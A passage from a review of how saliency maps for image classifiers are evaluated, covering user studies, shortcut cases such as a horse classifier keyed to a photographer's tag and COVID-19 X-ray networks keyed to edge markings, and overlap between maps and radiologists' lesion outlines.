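Papers that proposed new methods in 2026 often include user studies, but many of these studies do not test whether a map shows which pixels mattered to the classifier. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) shows 43 people the highlighted part of a photograph and asks them to name the object, then asks which map gives the clearest and most accurate explanation. This favours maps that highlight recognisable regions, but a classifier may need only scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) has 200 people say which of several objects a map refers to. This is a fair test of whether maps separate classes, but a program that outlined the named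 object without using the classifier would also pass.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. High trust is desirable only if the classification is right, and participants in *HIVE* believed most of the wrong predictions they saw.

### Shortcuts that maps helped to find

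A shortcut is a cue that predicts the class in the training photographs but has no real connection with it. The husky and wolf task comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who in 2016 trained a classifier on wolves photographed in snow and huskies photographed without it. People trusted the classifier less after seeing maps for its mistakes. Everyone in that study judged the classifier both before and after seeing the maps, so there was no separate comparison group. Colin and colleagues included one, and found that participants who saw Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's answers much better than those who saw none.

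This is good evidence that maps can help people find a shortcut. However, the researchers had planted the shortcut, and it covered a large area that anyone could name. The best-known cases without a planted shortcut come from reports about particular classifiers.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported on a classifier that recognised horses in a widely used collection of photographs. For some of the horse pictures, relevance propagation maps highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a picture of a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

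They could have found this shortcut without maps by comparing accuracy on horse pictures with and without the tag, but only if they had already suspected the tag. The map gave them a place to look. The edited pictures then showed that the tag affected the prediction, and would convince even someone who distrusted relevance propagation.

The three-pixel classifier shows why it helps to add the mark as well as remove it. Suppose pixel *a* is the tag and *b* is the horse. With all three pixels lit, removing the tag leaves the class probability at 0.982 because the horse is enough by itself, so the tag looks harmless. But adding the tag to an otherwise black image raises the probability from 0.018 to 0.881.

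DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same sources as the training images, but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Importance maps highlighted some areas of the lungs, but also text and markings near the edges of the image, such as the letters that label the patient's left or right side. Swapping these markings between X-rays changed the networks' outputs, which confirmed that the markings mattered.

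Here the test at other hospitals revealed a serious problem without any map. The source of the data also gave reason for concern, because X-rays with and without the disease came from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. The maps helped to explain the failure, but they weren't needed to decide whether to use the networks.

Case reports are a biased sample, because researchers publish maps that expose a shortcut and usually don't notice when a map misses one. The reports therefore can't be used to estimate how often people inspect a set of maps, find nothing wrong and approve a classifier that relies on a shortcut. Overall brightness or the noise of a particular scanner could act as a shortcut without showing up in any one place on the map. People may also ignore what the map shows. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and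 colleagues in which people looking for faults in a model relied mostly on its predicted labels rather than the maps.

A map that suggests the classifier uses a shortcut is a good reason to edit some images and run the classifier again, though a normal-looking map is only weak evidence that the classifier uses no shortcuts.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

In medicine, researchers often compare a map with the area an expert would mark. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best, but all seven methods did worse than other radiologists who marked the same images. The gap was larger for small or irregularly shaped abnormalities, as expected from a map made on a coarse grid.

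*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much closer match. On 912 CT images, the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 0.72. At that overlap, two regions of equal size would each cover about 84% of the other. The map's highest score fell inside the outline 91% of the time. In three to five cases, the map missed the lesion or barely highlighted it. Most of these lesions were smaller than 3 millimetres or had low contrast.

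A poor match may occur because the map misdescribes the classifier or because the classifier relies on the wrong part of the image. If a network detects a disease from a hospital's marking at the edge of the X-ray, a faithful map highlights the marking and has no overlap with the lesion. Overlap can also be low when both the classifier and the map are correct. For example, if a radiologist outlines a lesion that covers pixels *a* and *b*, a map of the smallest sufficient region at a cutoff of 0.5 correctly highlights only one of them, so the overlap is 0.5.

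A good match is ambiguous too, as it was in the earlier localisation tests. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that a map can look correct because it highlights the object, even when the network uses something else. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, also argues that looking at maps is not enough to judge whether they are faithful.

Replacing the lesion with plausible healthy tissue and running the classifier again can help show whether the map or the classifier is at fault. If the output for the disease stays high, the prediction doesn't require the lesion, and a map that gives the lesion low scores may well be right. But the result depends on the replacement tissue, and duplicated evidence elsewhere in the image can keep the output high even if the classifier uses the lesion. When several methods are compared on the same classifier, the classifier can't explain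 the differences between them, but the method whose map is closest to the outline isn't necessarily the most faithful.

In studies where doctors use the maps, other factors can also explain an improvement in their accuracy. In the CT study, three radiologists read each scan first without and then with a Grad-CAM map. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time. But they were seeing the scans for the second time, and they could tell from a highlighted spot that the AI had found something there, so either may account for some of the improvement. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* uses a similar design. Six intensive care doctors recorded a diagnosis for each X-ray, then immediately looked at the AI's heatmaps and recorded a final diagnosis.

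Both designs can show whether an AI system with maps helps doctors. To find out what the map itself adds, a study also needs doctors who see the AI's answer without a map. In an ImageNet study, Nguyen and colleagues included a group of people who saw only the network's label and confidence, and these alone accounted for about half of the largest improvement over the network working by itself.

In some medical studies, readers use the map to judge whether the AI used the right part of the image. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, shows them a map next to the AI's abnormality score for this purpose. The participants in *HIVE* could rarely make this judgement when the classifier was wrong. They were not experts, and doctors may do better because they know where a fracture or a tumour should be. But that knowledge only lets them catch a prediction based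 on the wrong area. If the prediction is wrong but based on the right bone, the map looks the same as it would for a correct prediction.
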